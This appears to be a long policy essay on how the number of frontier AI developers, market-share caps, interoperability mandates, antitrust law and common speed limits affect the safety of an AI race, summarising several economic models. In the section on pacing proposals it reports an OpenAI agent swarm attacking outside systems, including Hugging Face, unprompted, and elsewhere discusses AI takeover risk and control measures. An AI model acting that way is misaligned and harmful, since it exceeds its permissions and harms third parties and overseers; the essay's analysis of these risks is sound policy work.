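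Frontier developers in 2026 are closest to the bottom row, at least for released models, because anyone can compare those on public leaderboards. A duty to share model weights could then be harmful even if it brought in no new developers, because when the lead is smaller than *e*, halving it halves the leader's safety level. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend sharing technology to build trust and reduce enmity, but by their formula, sharing makes this kind of race safer only if it reduces enmity by a larger proportion than it reduces the lead.

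The model does not include how long development takes, so it cannot show whether extra teams bring AI sooner. It also leaves out budgets. The only downside of safety is lost speed, and a team with ten times the money of another faces the same choice between safety and speed.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety delays AGI's arrival but lowers the risk of "doom", a catastrophe that also hits the firms that lost the race.

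Their result on market structure compares industries that have the same total resources but divide them among different numbers of firms. In a more fragmented industry, each firm puts a larger share of its resources into speed. AGI therefore arrives sooner and is more dangerous, because the extra chips and staff used for speed are taken from safety. "The more firms you have, the riskier the race becomes," Dziuda said in an article from the University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026). A market-share cap would come close to this comparison if it moved customers and their revenue from the leader to developers further behind. The comparison would be less exact if the cap also reduced the industry's total income, and so its total resources.

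Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also identify a critical market size, below which a firm gains on average from achieving AGI. In larger markets, firms race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them, as in Tan's suicide region. As an invented example, suppose a safe AGI is worth 10 to the firm that builds it and nothing to the others, while a catastrophe is worth −20 to every firm. Winning has a positive expected value if the chance of catastrophe is below a third. If competition raises that chance to 40 per cent, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.

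A firm with no rivals would stop at that point and get zero, but a firm with rivals can't get zero by stopping, because somebody else will build AGI anyway. If a rival wins with an equally risky system, the firm's expected payoff is −0.4 × 20 = −8, so it would rather win and get −2. If the chance of catastrophe is 25 per cent with three firms and 40 per cent with four, the fourth firm takes the market past the critical size.

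Tan treats the danger of the technology as fixed. Here it depends on how firms split their resources, so a change in the number of firms can push the market into or out of the suicide region. This is the most serious form of the case against helping laggards, since one more developer could turn a race that firms expect to profit from into one where they expect winning to leave them worse off. It is much harder to say whether four real developers are above or below the cutoff, because that depends on how much they value winning and how much they fear disaster, and a regulator can observe neither.

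Giving every firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner. It also makes AGI safer if the number of firms is below the cutoff, and more dangerous if it is above. The likely reason is that below the cutoff, a firm values winning enough to use some of the extra resources to keep its own victory from being a disaster, while above it, the firm hurries because better-equipped rivals bring closer a rival's victory, which it fears even more than its own.

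So limits on computing power, a common proposal in AI governance, could make AGI more dangerous in a market with few firms. Dziuda instead suggests limiting the number of competitors, then supporting the remaining ones so that they have the resources for both safety and new capabilities. Subsidising chips for newcomers would do nearly the opposite. If the newcomers reached the frontier, the subsidy would add both competitors and resources, which is the worst combination in a market above the critical size.

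Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that consolidation improves welfare only in some environments. A slower race also delays any benefits of AGI, which presumably matters most when the risk is low. They also see promise in commitments. If one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and spend more on safety, they should slow down too, and all of them may end up better off. Convincing them is hard because rivals cannot easily see how many of its chips a firm devotes to safety.

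Their most surprising proposal is to add a developer, a government-sponsored project that would put safety ahead of speed. It could offer a safer route to AGI and encourage private firms to be more cautious, presumably because they would be less afraid of losing to a project that was unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The Harris School says that Switzerland is advancing a similar approach. In the authors' model, then, having more developers is not harmful in itself, and an extra one can help if it spends its resources differently. That does little to support a cap, because a company that survives thanks to a cap has the same commercial reasons to hurry as everyone else.

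### An opposite result from one of the same economists

A year earlier, Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, had found that extra competitors reduce recklessness. In that model, *N* players each decide how loosely to restrict a dangerous technology. Looser restrictions make a player's product stronger, but somewhere there is a threshold, unknown to all of them, beyond which the technology destroys everyone. A catastrophe costs each player 1, losing the contest costs nothing, and winning is worth π. The parameter α measures how decisive a technical advantage is. If all players are equally loose, the pressure on each to go a little further is

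α(*N* − 1)π / [*N*(*N* + π)].

The players can settle on a level of looseness only if this pressure is no greater than the proportional loss in everyone's chance of survival from loosening slightly more. If π is 0.1, the pressure is about a third lower with five players than with two. Two is the worst number of players whenever the gain from winning is smaller than the loss from a catastrophe. The worst number is higher for larger gains. It is three, for example, when the gain is three times the loss.

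The intuition is that a slightly bolder design rarely changes who wins a crowded contest. Polborn's result also relies on every player facing the same threshold, so that five equally cautious developers are no more dangerous than one. That assumption fits Polborn's main example, the physicists of 1942 who feared that any sufficiently large nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It fits AI less well, because one company's model can fail in ways that another's does not. If each developer's system had an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the combined risk would be about 4 per cent with two developers and nearly 10 per cent with five.

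Restraint in the earlier model also requires no resources, and a developer who chooses it gives up only competitive strength. AI developers need chips and researchers to make their systems safe, so the later model fits them better, and the direction it gives for the effect of adding firms is more credible. Still, the contrast shows how much the answer depends on details. In both models, a single developer would be more careful than two. Modellers of AI races no longer much dispute the general mechanism; Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, calls competitive underinvestment in safety familiar and sets out to measure its size.

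Polborn also finds that if α is high enough, every player drops all restrictions, regardless of the number of players or the size of the prize. If a small technical edge decides the contest, cutting the number of developers from five to three would accomplish little.

### One careful developer, or one powerful one

Taken to its conclusion, the argument favours a single developer. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research organisation Forethought, considers that possibility and tentatively concludes that merging the Western projects would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. Forethought stresses how uncertain this is and says that nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good.

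It accepts that one project would mean less racing between Western developers, but doubts the difference would be large. Teams inside the project could still compete with one another, and regulation could restrain several projects without merging them. Rivals also examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible, and a merger would remove their incentives to do so.

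Merging Western AI projects could either ease or intensify the race with China. A merged project would pool Western chips and might build a longer lead, which would leave more time to pause at a dangerous moment. But China might respond by merging its own projects and trying harder to steal model weights. A government that had justified the merger by the need to beat China might also find it politically difficult to stop and test.

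A sole developer would also face fewer checks, since it would have no rivals to audit it and no commercial need to sell its best systems. It would probably be close to the US government, which would combine two centres of power. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* describes a possible outcome of extremely fast AI progress, in which the first project to build AGI might choose to give power back to others but nobody could make it do so. The forum post *AI centralization and the One Ring* suggests that having several projects could remove much of this worry.

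A government could try to supply the checks a single project would lack by imposing rules, such as limits on how the project uses its money or a requirement to disclose its risk analyses. Forethought objects that such rules are only policy, and that a very powerful project could abandon them more easily than it could eliminate competitors.

Much of the disagreement stems from different estimates of how likely AI is to escape human control. Forethought puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which it says is lower than many people's estimates. Suppose that a merger would cut the chance of an AI takeover by a fifth but add three percentage points to the chance of a permanent dictatorship, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Someone who thinks the chance of takeover is 10 per cent should oppose the merger, because it would prevent two percentage points of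 risk and add three. Someone who thinks the chance is 40 per cent should support the merger, because it would prevent eight points and add three.

This reply is strongest against a monopoly. It is much weaker when the choice is between eight developers and three, because three companies can still expose one another's misconduct. But cutting the number to three also improves safety less than cutting it to one. In the simplest case of Armstrong and colleagues' model, with μ and *e* at 1, going from eight teams to three lowers the risk of disaster from 88 per cent to 67, and most of the remaining risk disappears only when the last two teams merge.

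### Whether a mandate adds anyone to the race

These arguments assume that the policies would create or keep in business companies that can train frontier models. An interoperability mandate might mainly help companies that resell access to existing models or build applications on them. Those companies have no frontier model to rush, so they shouldn't be counted as additional racers.

Competition among firms that buy access to a model may even improve safety in the ordinary sense of fewer mistakes. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one provider that sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies using it to answer customers. The model's mistakes can damage the firms' reputations or lead to fines, and the firms can reduce these mistakes by training the model further on their own data. A firm with fewer mistakes has lower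 costs and wins business from its rivals. Competition therefore generally leads these firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's profits.

The provider may invest too little, because its fees capture only part of what its safety work is worth to the firms. Tsoy's model covers errors such as toxic replies and unqualified legal advice but deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks, so it gives no reason to think that having many application makers would stop a provider from taking reckless risks at the frontier. But it suggests that policymakers could open the market for applications without expecting the harm that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find among developers.

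The two groups are partly linked. Revenue from applications pays for models, so a thriving application market makes it more profitable to train better models. Portability could also keep a weak frontier developer in business by sending it customers who would otherwise have stayed with the leader. But even a developer that receives a rival's weights needs chips and researchers to train the next model.

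Forethought suggests two access rules to limit a leading developer. One would require the leader to sell cheap access to models close to its best, which would mostly help customers and application makers. The other would require it to sell other AGI projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power of its best one. This would help rival developers catch up, so it is open to the objection that a shorter lead leaves less room for caution.

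Forethought also sketches a single project that would only train and safety-test the underlying models. It would have to share models close to its best with many private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell access. Customers could still choose between sellers, even though nobody would be racing to train the next model. A 30 per cent cap would be compatible with this arrangement if it applied to each seller's market share, but not if it applied to the share held by the model's developer.

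## The case for regulating speed and conduct directly

A single developer that sold its model through many private companies would work much like an electricity network, where one firm owns the wires and several sell power over them. Most governments regulate the network owner's prices, safety and treatment of customers rather than build a second set of wires to create competition. Some writers on AI policy would treat frontier developers the same way. Others would let developers compete but impose a common rule, a limit on speed or conduct that binds every developer equally. Both approaches regulate what developers do without trying to change how many there are.

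### Treating developers as utilities

Korinek and Vipra took the utility approach in the 2023 draft of their paper, arguing that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several can. If a frontier model costs $10 billion to train, four developers spend $40 billion to offer four similar products, and customers eventually pay for all four. But a monopolist's customers can't protect themselves by switching to a competitor, so Korinek and Vipra wanted regulators to hold the most capable models to standards of safety, privacy, reliability, non-discrimination and interoperability. Antitrust authorities would keep the market open to challengers and stop the leader from extending its power into applications.

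Interoperability is on that list to protect the customers of a dominant firm, so it does not depend on new frontier developers appearing.

Utility regulation could also reduce the pressure to race. A regulator that lets a utility recover its approved costs through its prices can include the cost of safety tests, so they don't come out of profits. A limit on profits also reduces the reward for winning. But economists have known since the 1960s that a utility tends to buy too much equipment if it may earn a generous fixed return on whatever it buys. An AI developer's equipment is chips and data centres, so a badly designed profit rule could encourage it to build bigger models sooner. The regulator would have to approve large training runs as well as prices, and would then be controlling speed directly.

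The approach best suits a market that has settled into one or two firms. In late 2026, several companies were still overtaking one another every few months, and a rule on prices would not stop any of them from rushing to take the lead.

### Proposals to slow everyone at once

In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed a common limit on speed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). Amodei gives two reasons for now favouring a slowdown. First, AI has begun to speed up its own development, a process known as recursive self-improvement. Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked outside computer systems, including those of the AI company Hugging Face, without being instructed to. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. Amodei argues that a pause would have achieved little in 2023, when models were too weak to show how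 advanced AI might go wrong, but that an extra year or two would now be very useful to alignment researchers.

The plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic has committed to this on its own. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Third, the governments of those countries would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

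Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) turned the plan into principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei still rejects a complete stop, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

*AI 2040: Plan A* (2026), by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, concentrates on relations between the United States and China. According to Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), the plan outlines how the threat of sabotaging or destroying a rival's data centres might keep the two countries cooperating.

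Under a common rule, a careful developer need not lose its place, because its rivals have to run the same extra tests.

### When two rivals would keep to a slowdown

Fudenberg and Koh ask whether firms that care only about profit would ever slow down without a government's help. In their model, two firms each choose at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a full stop to top speed. A safety threshold, representing the level of AI that alignment research and institutions can handle, rises steadily but more slowly than a firm can develop at top speed. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. Once either exceeds it, a disaster can happen at any time and would permanently end both firms' profits.

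Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour. In racing, both firms always develop at top speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other at the threshold advance only as fast as it rises and take no risk. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up, and the leader decides whether to slow down and let it catch up.

A pattern is stable if neither firm can gain by abandoning it alone. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own capability, β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and *g* the speed of safety progress as a fraction of top speed. If the rate of disaster above the threshold is a constant λ, the results are:

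| Rate of disaster | What is stable |
|---|---|
| λ below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Racing only |
| λ between the two limits | Racing and pacing |
| λ above (1 − *g*)α | Pacing only |

The upper limit is the extra profit growth a firm gets by racing while its rival goes slowly. The lower limit is the extra growth each firm gets when both race, which is smaller because each firm's progress hurts the other. Suppose these limits are 30 and 10 per cent a year. If the risk of disaster is below 10 per cent a year, the firms race, and both prefer racing to an agreement to slow down. If the risk is above 30 per cent, racing is no longer stable, because a leading firm gains by slowing for a while even if its rival never does.

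An annual risk of 9 per cent would be appalling for everyone else, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits, so no voluntary pact between them would hold at that level. The public would need a law with penalties large enough to make both firms act against their own wishes.

Between the two limits, each firm's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Suppose the risk is 15 per cent a year and the discount rate is 20 per cent, net of the growth that firms would have under pacing. The leader is at the threshold, and its rival would need six months to catch up if the leader paced. Racing on is worth 4 times the leader's current annual profit. Pacing is worth about 4.5 times if the rival also paces once it is level, but only 3.7 times if the rival keeps racing. A government could change the outcome just by making each firm confident that the other will pace.

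The firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model, unlike the players in Tan's, watch each other and respond, so a firm that starts racing can expect its rival to do the same.

If the leading firm is already far above the threshold, it prefers to race forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean a long period of lost growth while the danger continued. Faster safety progress and more patient firms both make pacing easier to sustain. However, when the danger grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold, racing can remain stable even if safety advances almost as fast as AI.

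Hidden capabilities make pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed delay between developing a capability and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. A firm that cheats can then build a lead before the other responds. In the example above, pacing is stable only if the delay is shorter than about 15 months, or about six months if the risk is 12 per cent instead of 15. An evaluator inside each company could shorten the delay by reporting progress before release, and Fudenberg and Koh mention METR, an organisation that tests AI models, as one that might do this. Amodei's first step could therefore determine whether developers keep to the second, as well as improve safety practices.

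The model takes safety progress as given, so firms cannot speed it up by moving staff and chips to safety work. It also assumes both firms know where the threshold is, though no real developer knows this.

### Agreements that can look like a cartel

Under American antitrust law, agreements between rivals to make less of something or to improve it more slowly are suspect. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company. They claim that the four companies illegally agreed to slow down and so made subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Most of the alleged coordination happened in public on the day of the essay, when Sam Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis responded favourably to it.

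*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint is based on such statements. They include Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. To win, the plaintiffs have to prove an agreement, since companies may lawfully follow one another's example. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that they also do not object to companies asking the government for regulation.

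Developers that agree to slow down may not be able to defend the agreement on safety grounds. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an association of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe structures. The Court held that defendants cannot justify a restraint by arguing that competition is itself harmful. Developers would be making much the same argument if they defended a slowdown by saying that competition makes AI dangerous.

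Even a weak case can deter companies, because successful plaintiffs normally collect three times their losses. If ten million subscribers had each lost $5 a month for a year, the tripled damages would be $1.8 billion. Felstead (2025) argues in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that the mere possibility of antitrust action may discourage developers from working together on safety. Anthropic asked regulators in 2024 for guidance on what the law allows. That year the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, in which they had accepted that such collaboration can benefit consumers.

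Felstead's list of useful collaborations includes testing one another's models, reporting incidents, pooling computing power for safety work, setting standards and agreeing to pause if a model crosses a danger threshold. These carry very different legal risks. OpenAI and Anthropic have already tested each other's models, which takes nothing away from customers. A joint pause would make customers wait longer for new products, so it is much closer to the restrictions on output that antitrust law is meant to prevent.

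Felstead recommends legislation modelled on existing rules for information sharing and joint research, along with guidance from regulators. The main American law on joint research, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, requires courts to weigh a joint venture's benefits against its harms. Partners who notify the authorities in time are liable only for actual losses instead of triple damages. Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies in 2004, though not to the companies that take part in them. But the Act excludes most agreements that restrict a partner's other research. Two developers could probably use it to build a joint test for dangerous biological knowledge, but not to delay each other's next models.

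The Department of Justice can tell companies in advance that it does not intend to challenge a plan, but its letter does not stop private plaintiffs like the four subscribers from suing. A pact on speed would be safest with an explicit exemption from Congress, though a law that set the speed limit itself would make a pact unnecessary.

### The White House Accord

The US government has so far chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip-maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being Trump's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

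- controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them too
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

None of the four limits how fast a company may develop AI. A developer could double its speed and still comply, as long as its controls and auditors kept up. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, but the Accord does not exempt them from antitrust law if they discuss delaying models.

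It creates no new legal requirements either, though it mentions that laws may eventually follow. Trump called it morally binding. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes it as deliberately light-touch. Basu reports that Amodei considered it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility.

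The Accord could still make a later speed limit easier to enforce. Auditors who already know how a company trains its models are well placed to notice if it trains one sooner or faster than the limit allows. But enforcement would require them to report to someone outside the company, and under the Accord they report to a committee of the company's own board.

### How caps and access rules would affect a pact

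Competition policy would make a slowdown harder to agree on if it brought in more developers. Suppose each signatory has a 95 per cent chance of keeping its word in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that all of them do so is 81 per cent with four signatories and 66 per cent with eight. A duty to share model weights could do the most damage, because the recipients might include companies that never signed.

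A market-share cap might also make cheating less tempting. Fudenberg and Koh do not study caps, but the example above illustrates the effect. Suppose a cap limits how many customers a firm that races alone can take from its rival, so that its extra growth falls from 30 to 20 per cent a year, while the gain when both race stays at 10. Pacing would still become possible at the same level of risk, but racing would stop being stable once the risk passed 20 per cent instead of 30. At a risk of 15 per cent, the firms could also tolerate a delay of about three years in detecting cheating, instead of 15 months.

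Interoperability could have the opposite effect. If customers can switch to a better AI system overnight, a firm that cheats and secretly pulls ahead gains more business as soon as it deploys its system. If that raised the gain from racing alone to 40 per cent, pacing would survive a delay of only about ten months. But those customers could leave just as easily when a rival caught up, which would reduce the reward for cheating. The model doesn't include switching costs, so it leaves out this benefit. It is therefore hard to predict whether portability would help or hurt pacing. A cap looks more helpful, as long as it restrains the firms already in the race without adding new ones.

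Pacts hold best among a few firms that meet often and can see what the others are doing. Antitrust authorities look for these same conditions when they suspect a price cartel.

### Who sets the limit, and who can escape it

The companies asking for limits on the pace of AI development are already in the lead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who warn that intervention could protect incumbents and their profits.

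Some of this protection would come from the cost of compliance. If embedded evaluators cost every developer $50 million a year, Anthropic would spend less than 0.1 per cent of its late-2026 revenue on them, while a newcomer with revenue of $1 billion would spend 5 per cent.

The form of the limit matters more. A rule that let every developer improve its models by the same amount each year would preserve the leader's advantage, but a ceiling on capability that rose as safety research advanced would make the leader wait while others caught up. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing works in the second way, so the leader loses its lead. A frontrunner that sincerely wanted to slow the race should be willing to accept a ceiling, so asking it to accept one would be a fair test of its motives.

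Enforcement is the weaker part of the case. Officials can count chips and training runs, but much recent progress comes from AI systems that improve the research itself, which is harder to measure. Legislatures are also slow. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. If Congress took two years to pass a limit based on today's training methods, developers might have moved on by then. A law could instead let an agency adjust the limit, but the agency would depend on the companies for expertise, which increases the danger of regulatory capture.

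A national limit also leaves foreign developers free to continue. Amodei proposes seeking cooperation with China on safety while keeping American export controls on chips. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports on Team Human, a public campaign that demands an international agreement to slow AI down. Without such an agreement, the length of any American slowdown would depend on the size of the American lead over the best foreign models and how much of it the government was prepared to give up.

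## How the prize, the lead and the number of developers set a race's speed

A policy that shrinks the prize may also add developers, so it could both slow a race and speed it up. Weighing the two effects requires a model that contains both, such as the one in the economist Li Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model also includes the value of a lead, which is how much a given head start raises a developer's chance of winning the prize.

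The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer chooses what share of its computing power to use for capability research and keeps that share fixed. Safety research gets 5 per cent, and the rest goes to serving customers. A developer that does more capability research finishes sooner but gives safety researchers less time to learn how to control each new level of AI. A catastrophe at any one developer destroys what every developer owns.

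If there is no catastrophe, every developer ends up with a business worth *B*, and one of them also wins a commercial prize worth Π. Each month of lead over a rival multiplies a developer's odds of beating that rival to the prize by e^κ. In the main scenario κ is 0.075, so a developer that finishes a year ahead of two level rivals wins 55 per cent of the time, compared with a third if all three finish together. If κ is 0, the winner is random regardless of who finishes first, while at very high values the first to finish is almost certain to win.

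### What a month of delay costs

Suppose that *N* developers are going at the same speed and one of them considers finishing a month later.

Gan measures danger as a hazard that adds up over time. A total hazard of *H* means a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a total of 0.12 gives about 11 per cent. *V* is the hazard that would disappear if all *N* developers took an extra month. Each developer causes one *N*th of the total, so a developer that delays alone removes only *V*/*N*.

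The developer would also get its money a month later, which costs it a fraction *r*, the monthly discount rate. And it would be less likely to win. Its chance falls from 1/*N* by about κ(1/*N*)(1 − 1/*N*), which costs it that fraction of Π. Compared with the *B* + Π/*N* that it could expect before, the loss is κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*, where

π = Π/(Π + *NB*)

is the contested share of all the value in the industry. The delay is worthwhile if *V*/*N* is at least *r* + κ(*N* − 1)π/*N*. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives

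*V* ≥ *Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Gan calls the right-hand side a hurdle. When the hurdle is high, developers reject delays that would remove a lot of danger, so the race is faster.

A common rule that delays everyone by a month removes the whole of *V*, and it leaves each developer's chance of winning unchanged. The developers as a group should accept the delay whenever *V* is at least *r*. (This is the rule that would maximise their joint profits, so the public might want a slower one.)

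With three developers, a discount rate of 0.25 per cent a month and half of all value contested, the racing hurdle is 8.25 per cent a month, 33 times as high as under a common rule. Impatience accounts for 0.25 percentage points of this, and the contest for the prize accounts for 7.5. The other 0.5 points arise because each developer counts only a third of the danger it creates.

### Racing compared with a common rule

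In this scenario, three racing developers get through the takeoff period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent probability of catastrophe. If all three followed a common rule, they would take 69 months and the probability would be 6 per cent.

| Case | Hurdle (% a month) | Computing power spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
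| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize (κ = 0) | 0.75 | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Three developers, κ or π halved | 4.5 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Two developers | 5.0 | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three developers | 8.25 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four developers | 10.6 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three developers, κ doubled | 15.75 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

Developers can't go above 95 per cent because safety research takes the other 5, so a fifth developer makes no further difference. A single developer would have no rivals to beat, so it would choose the same pace as under the common rule. That agrees with the case for merging developers, but the model does not account for a developer misusing its power.

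Halving the value of a lead lowers the risk by 26 percentage points, slightly more than removing one of the three developers does. The best common rule that delays the end of the takeoff period by no more than 12 months does slightly better, reducing the risk to 47 per cent. So a competition policy that halved the value of a lead without bringing in new developers would reduce the risk about as much as a compulsory delay of up to a year.

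It is harder to say how much of the racing is due to the prize, because the answer depends on which cause is removed first. If speed no longer affected who won the prize, the risk would fall from 75 to 12 per cent, which is 91 per cent of the reduction that the common rule achieves. But if each developer first began to count all the danger it creates, that alone would cut the risk to 33 per cent, and ending the contest would then account for only 39 per cent of the reduction. The two causes multiply each other, since a developer that ignores two-thirds of the danger will take more risks for any prize. Gan averages the two orders and attributes 65 per cent of the reduction to ending the contest.

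Requiring more safety work reduces risk less if the rule doesn't also limit speed. If every developer had to devote 25 per cent of its computing power to safety, racing developers would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50 to 75 per cent, taking computing power away from customers. The risk would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also set the pace. This is why Gan expects the White House Accord not to slow the race.

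### How much depends on the inputs

The numbers are illustrative. Gan takes the 18 months, the 75 per cent and the three companies from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes the speed of the race, by having racing developers spend half their computing power on capability research, and then works out how valuable a lead must be to make that their best choice. This calculation determines only the product of κ and π, and the even split between contested and uncontested value is another assumption. The scenario therefore shows how strong developers' motive would have to be to explain such a race, but nobody has measured that motive.

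The result depends a good deal on the assumed level of risk. Gan repeats the exercise with a 25 per cent probability of catastrophe at full speed, and resets κ so that developers still race at 50 per cent. The racing hurdle is then about 1.7 per cent a month, or 6.9 times the common rule's. A common rule still lowers the risk, from 25 per cent to just under 4 per cent. The contest's average contribution to the gap falls from 65 to 44 per cent.

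Below about 12 per cent, no value of κ fits the assumed speed, because impatience and disregard for others are enough to make developers go faster than that. Surveys of AI researchers report medians of 5 to 10 per cent. Those estimates don't assume a full-speed takeoff, so they should be lower than the model's figure. Still, a developer that believed them would race even if it won nothing by being faster, and neither a cap nor an interoperability mandate would slow it much.

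Slowing down is also worthwhile only if the extra time makes AI safer. In the main scenario, a year of safety research at the usual rate cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by nearly two-thirds. If researchers learned nothing, extra months would only prolong the exposure to dangerous systems, and there would be no reason for racing developers to slow down or for a common rule to require it.

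### A cap that shrinks the prize and adds developers

A market-share cap lowers Π, since the winner can't serve everyone who wants its product. It may also raise *N*. Gan does not model caps, so the table below is a new calculation from Gan's formula, with *r* still at 0.25 per cent, κ still at 0.075, and a cap that halves a starting prize of 3*B*. In one column, all developers share equally the customers the winner turns away, so the removed value adds to what each keeps anyway. In the other, those customers go without or settle for something worse, so the value is lost. The entries are hurdles in per cent a month.

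| Developers | No cap | Half the prize removed and shared equally | Half the prize removed and lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.25 | 4.5 | 5.75 |
| 4 | 10.6 | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 6.9 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 14.0 | 7.75 | 9.0 |
| 7 | 15.25 | 8.5 | 9.7 |

If the number of developers stays at three, the cap cuts the hurdle from 8.25 to 4.5. This has the same effect as halving π in the earlier table, so the risk falls from 75 to 49 per cent. A fourth developer raises the hurdle to 5.8 and the risk to a little under 60 per cent. It takes seven developers to make the race faster than it was without the cap. If the value the cap removes is lost rather than shared, the hurdle is almost exactly back to its original level with five developers and above it with six. Sharing works better because it gives every developer more to lose in a catastrophe.

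So in this scenario a cap can bring in one or two developers and still slow the race. If the market would otherwise have shrunk to two developers, however, the hurdle to compare against is 5.0. A cap that kept three in business would lower the hurdle slightly, to 4.5, if the value were shared and raise it to 5.75 if the value were lost. A cap that kept four in business would speed up the race in both cases.

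The result is also much less favourable at the lower level of risk. A cap that halves and shares the prize lowers the hurdle from 1.7 to about 1.2 with three developers and 1.6 with four, but raises it to about 2.0 with five. One extra developer nearly cancels the benefit. If the value is lost rather than shared, one extra developer raises the hurdle to 1.8, which more than cancels the benefit. A cap has less effect here because the prize is a smaller part of the motive.

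Halving the prize is only a guess. With four developers under a 30 per cent cap, each must have between 10 and 30 per cent of the market, so the largest share can exceed the smallest by at most 20 percentage points. The cap could therefore cut the prize by more than half if the prize is customers, but not if it is mostly military and political power, as in Tan's model. The developers in Gan's model care about what they will own at the end of the takeoff period and ignore earlier revenue, so a cap on today's sales would slow them only if they expected it to last until then.

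Gan finds that when one developer slows down a little, its rivals slow down too if Π/*B* is greater than *N*(*N* − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With three developers and a prize of 3*B*, the two are equal and the rivals don't react. A cap lowers Π/*B* and each new developer raises *N*(*N* − 2), so either change would make rivals speed up in response to a small unilateral slowdown. In the main scenario, larger slowdowns do lead rivals to slow down, but only modestly. If one developer adopts the pace of the common rule, the other two cut their research from 50 to 35 per cent of computing power, and the risk falls to 57 per cent. This reduction in risk is about a quarter of what the rule would achieve if it bound all three.

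### What easier switching does to the value of a lead

Interoperability mainly affects κ, and could raise or lower it. Gan says one reason arriving first might not settle who leads is that customers can switch to a later model. By that reasoning, portability lowers κ. If it halved κ, a year's head start would multiply a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.6 instead of 2.5.

But customers who can switch easily can also all move at once to whichever developer is ahead. If this doubled κ, a year's lead would multiply a developer's odds of winning by 6. A seven-week lead, about the recent median, would raise its chance of winning against two rivals level with each other from 33 to 39 per cent, rather than to 36 per cent as in the main scenario.

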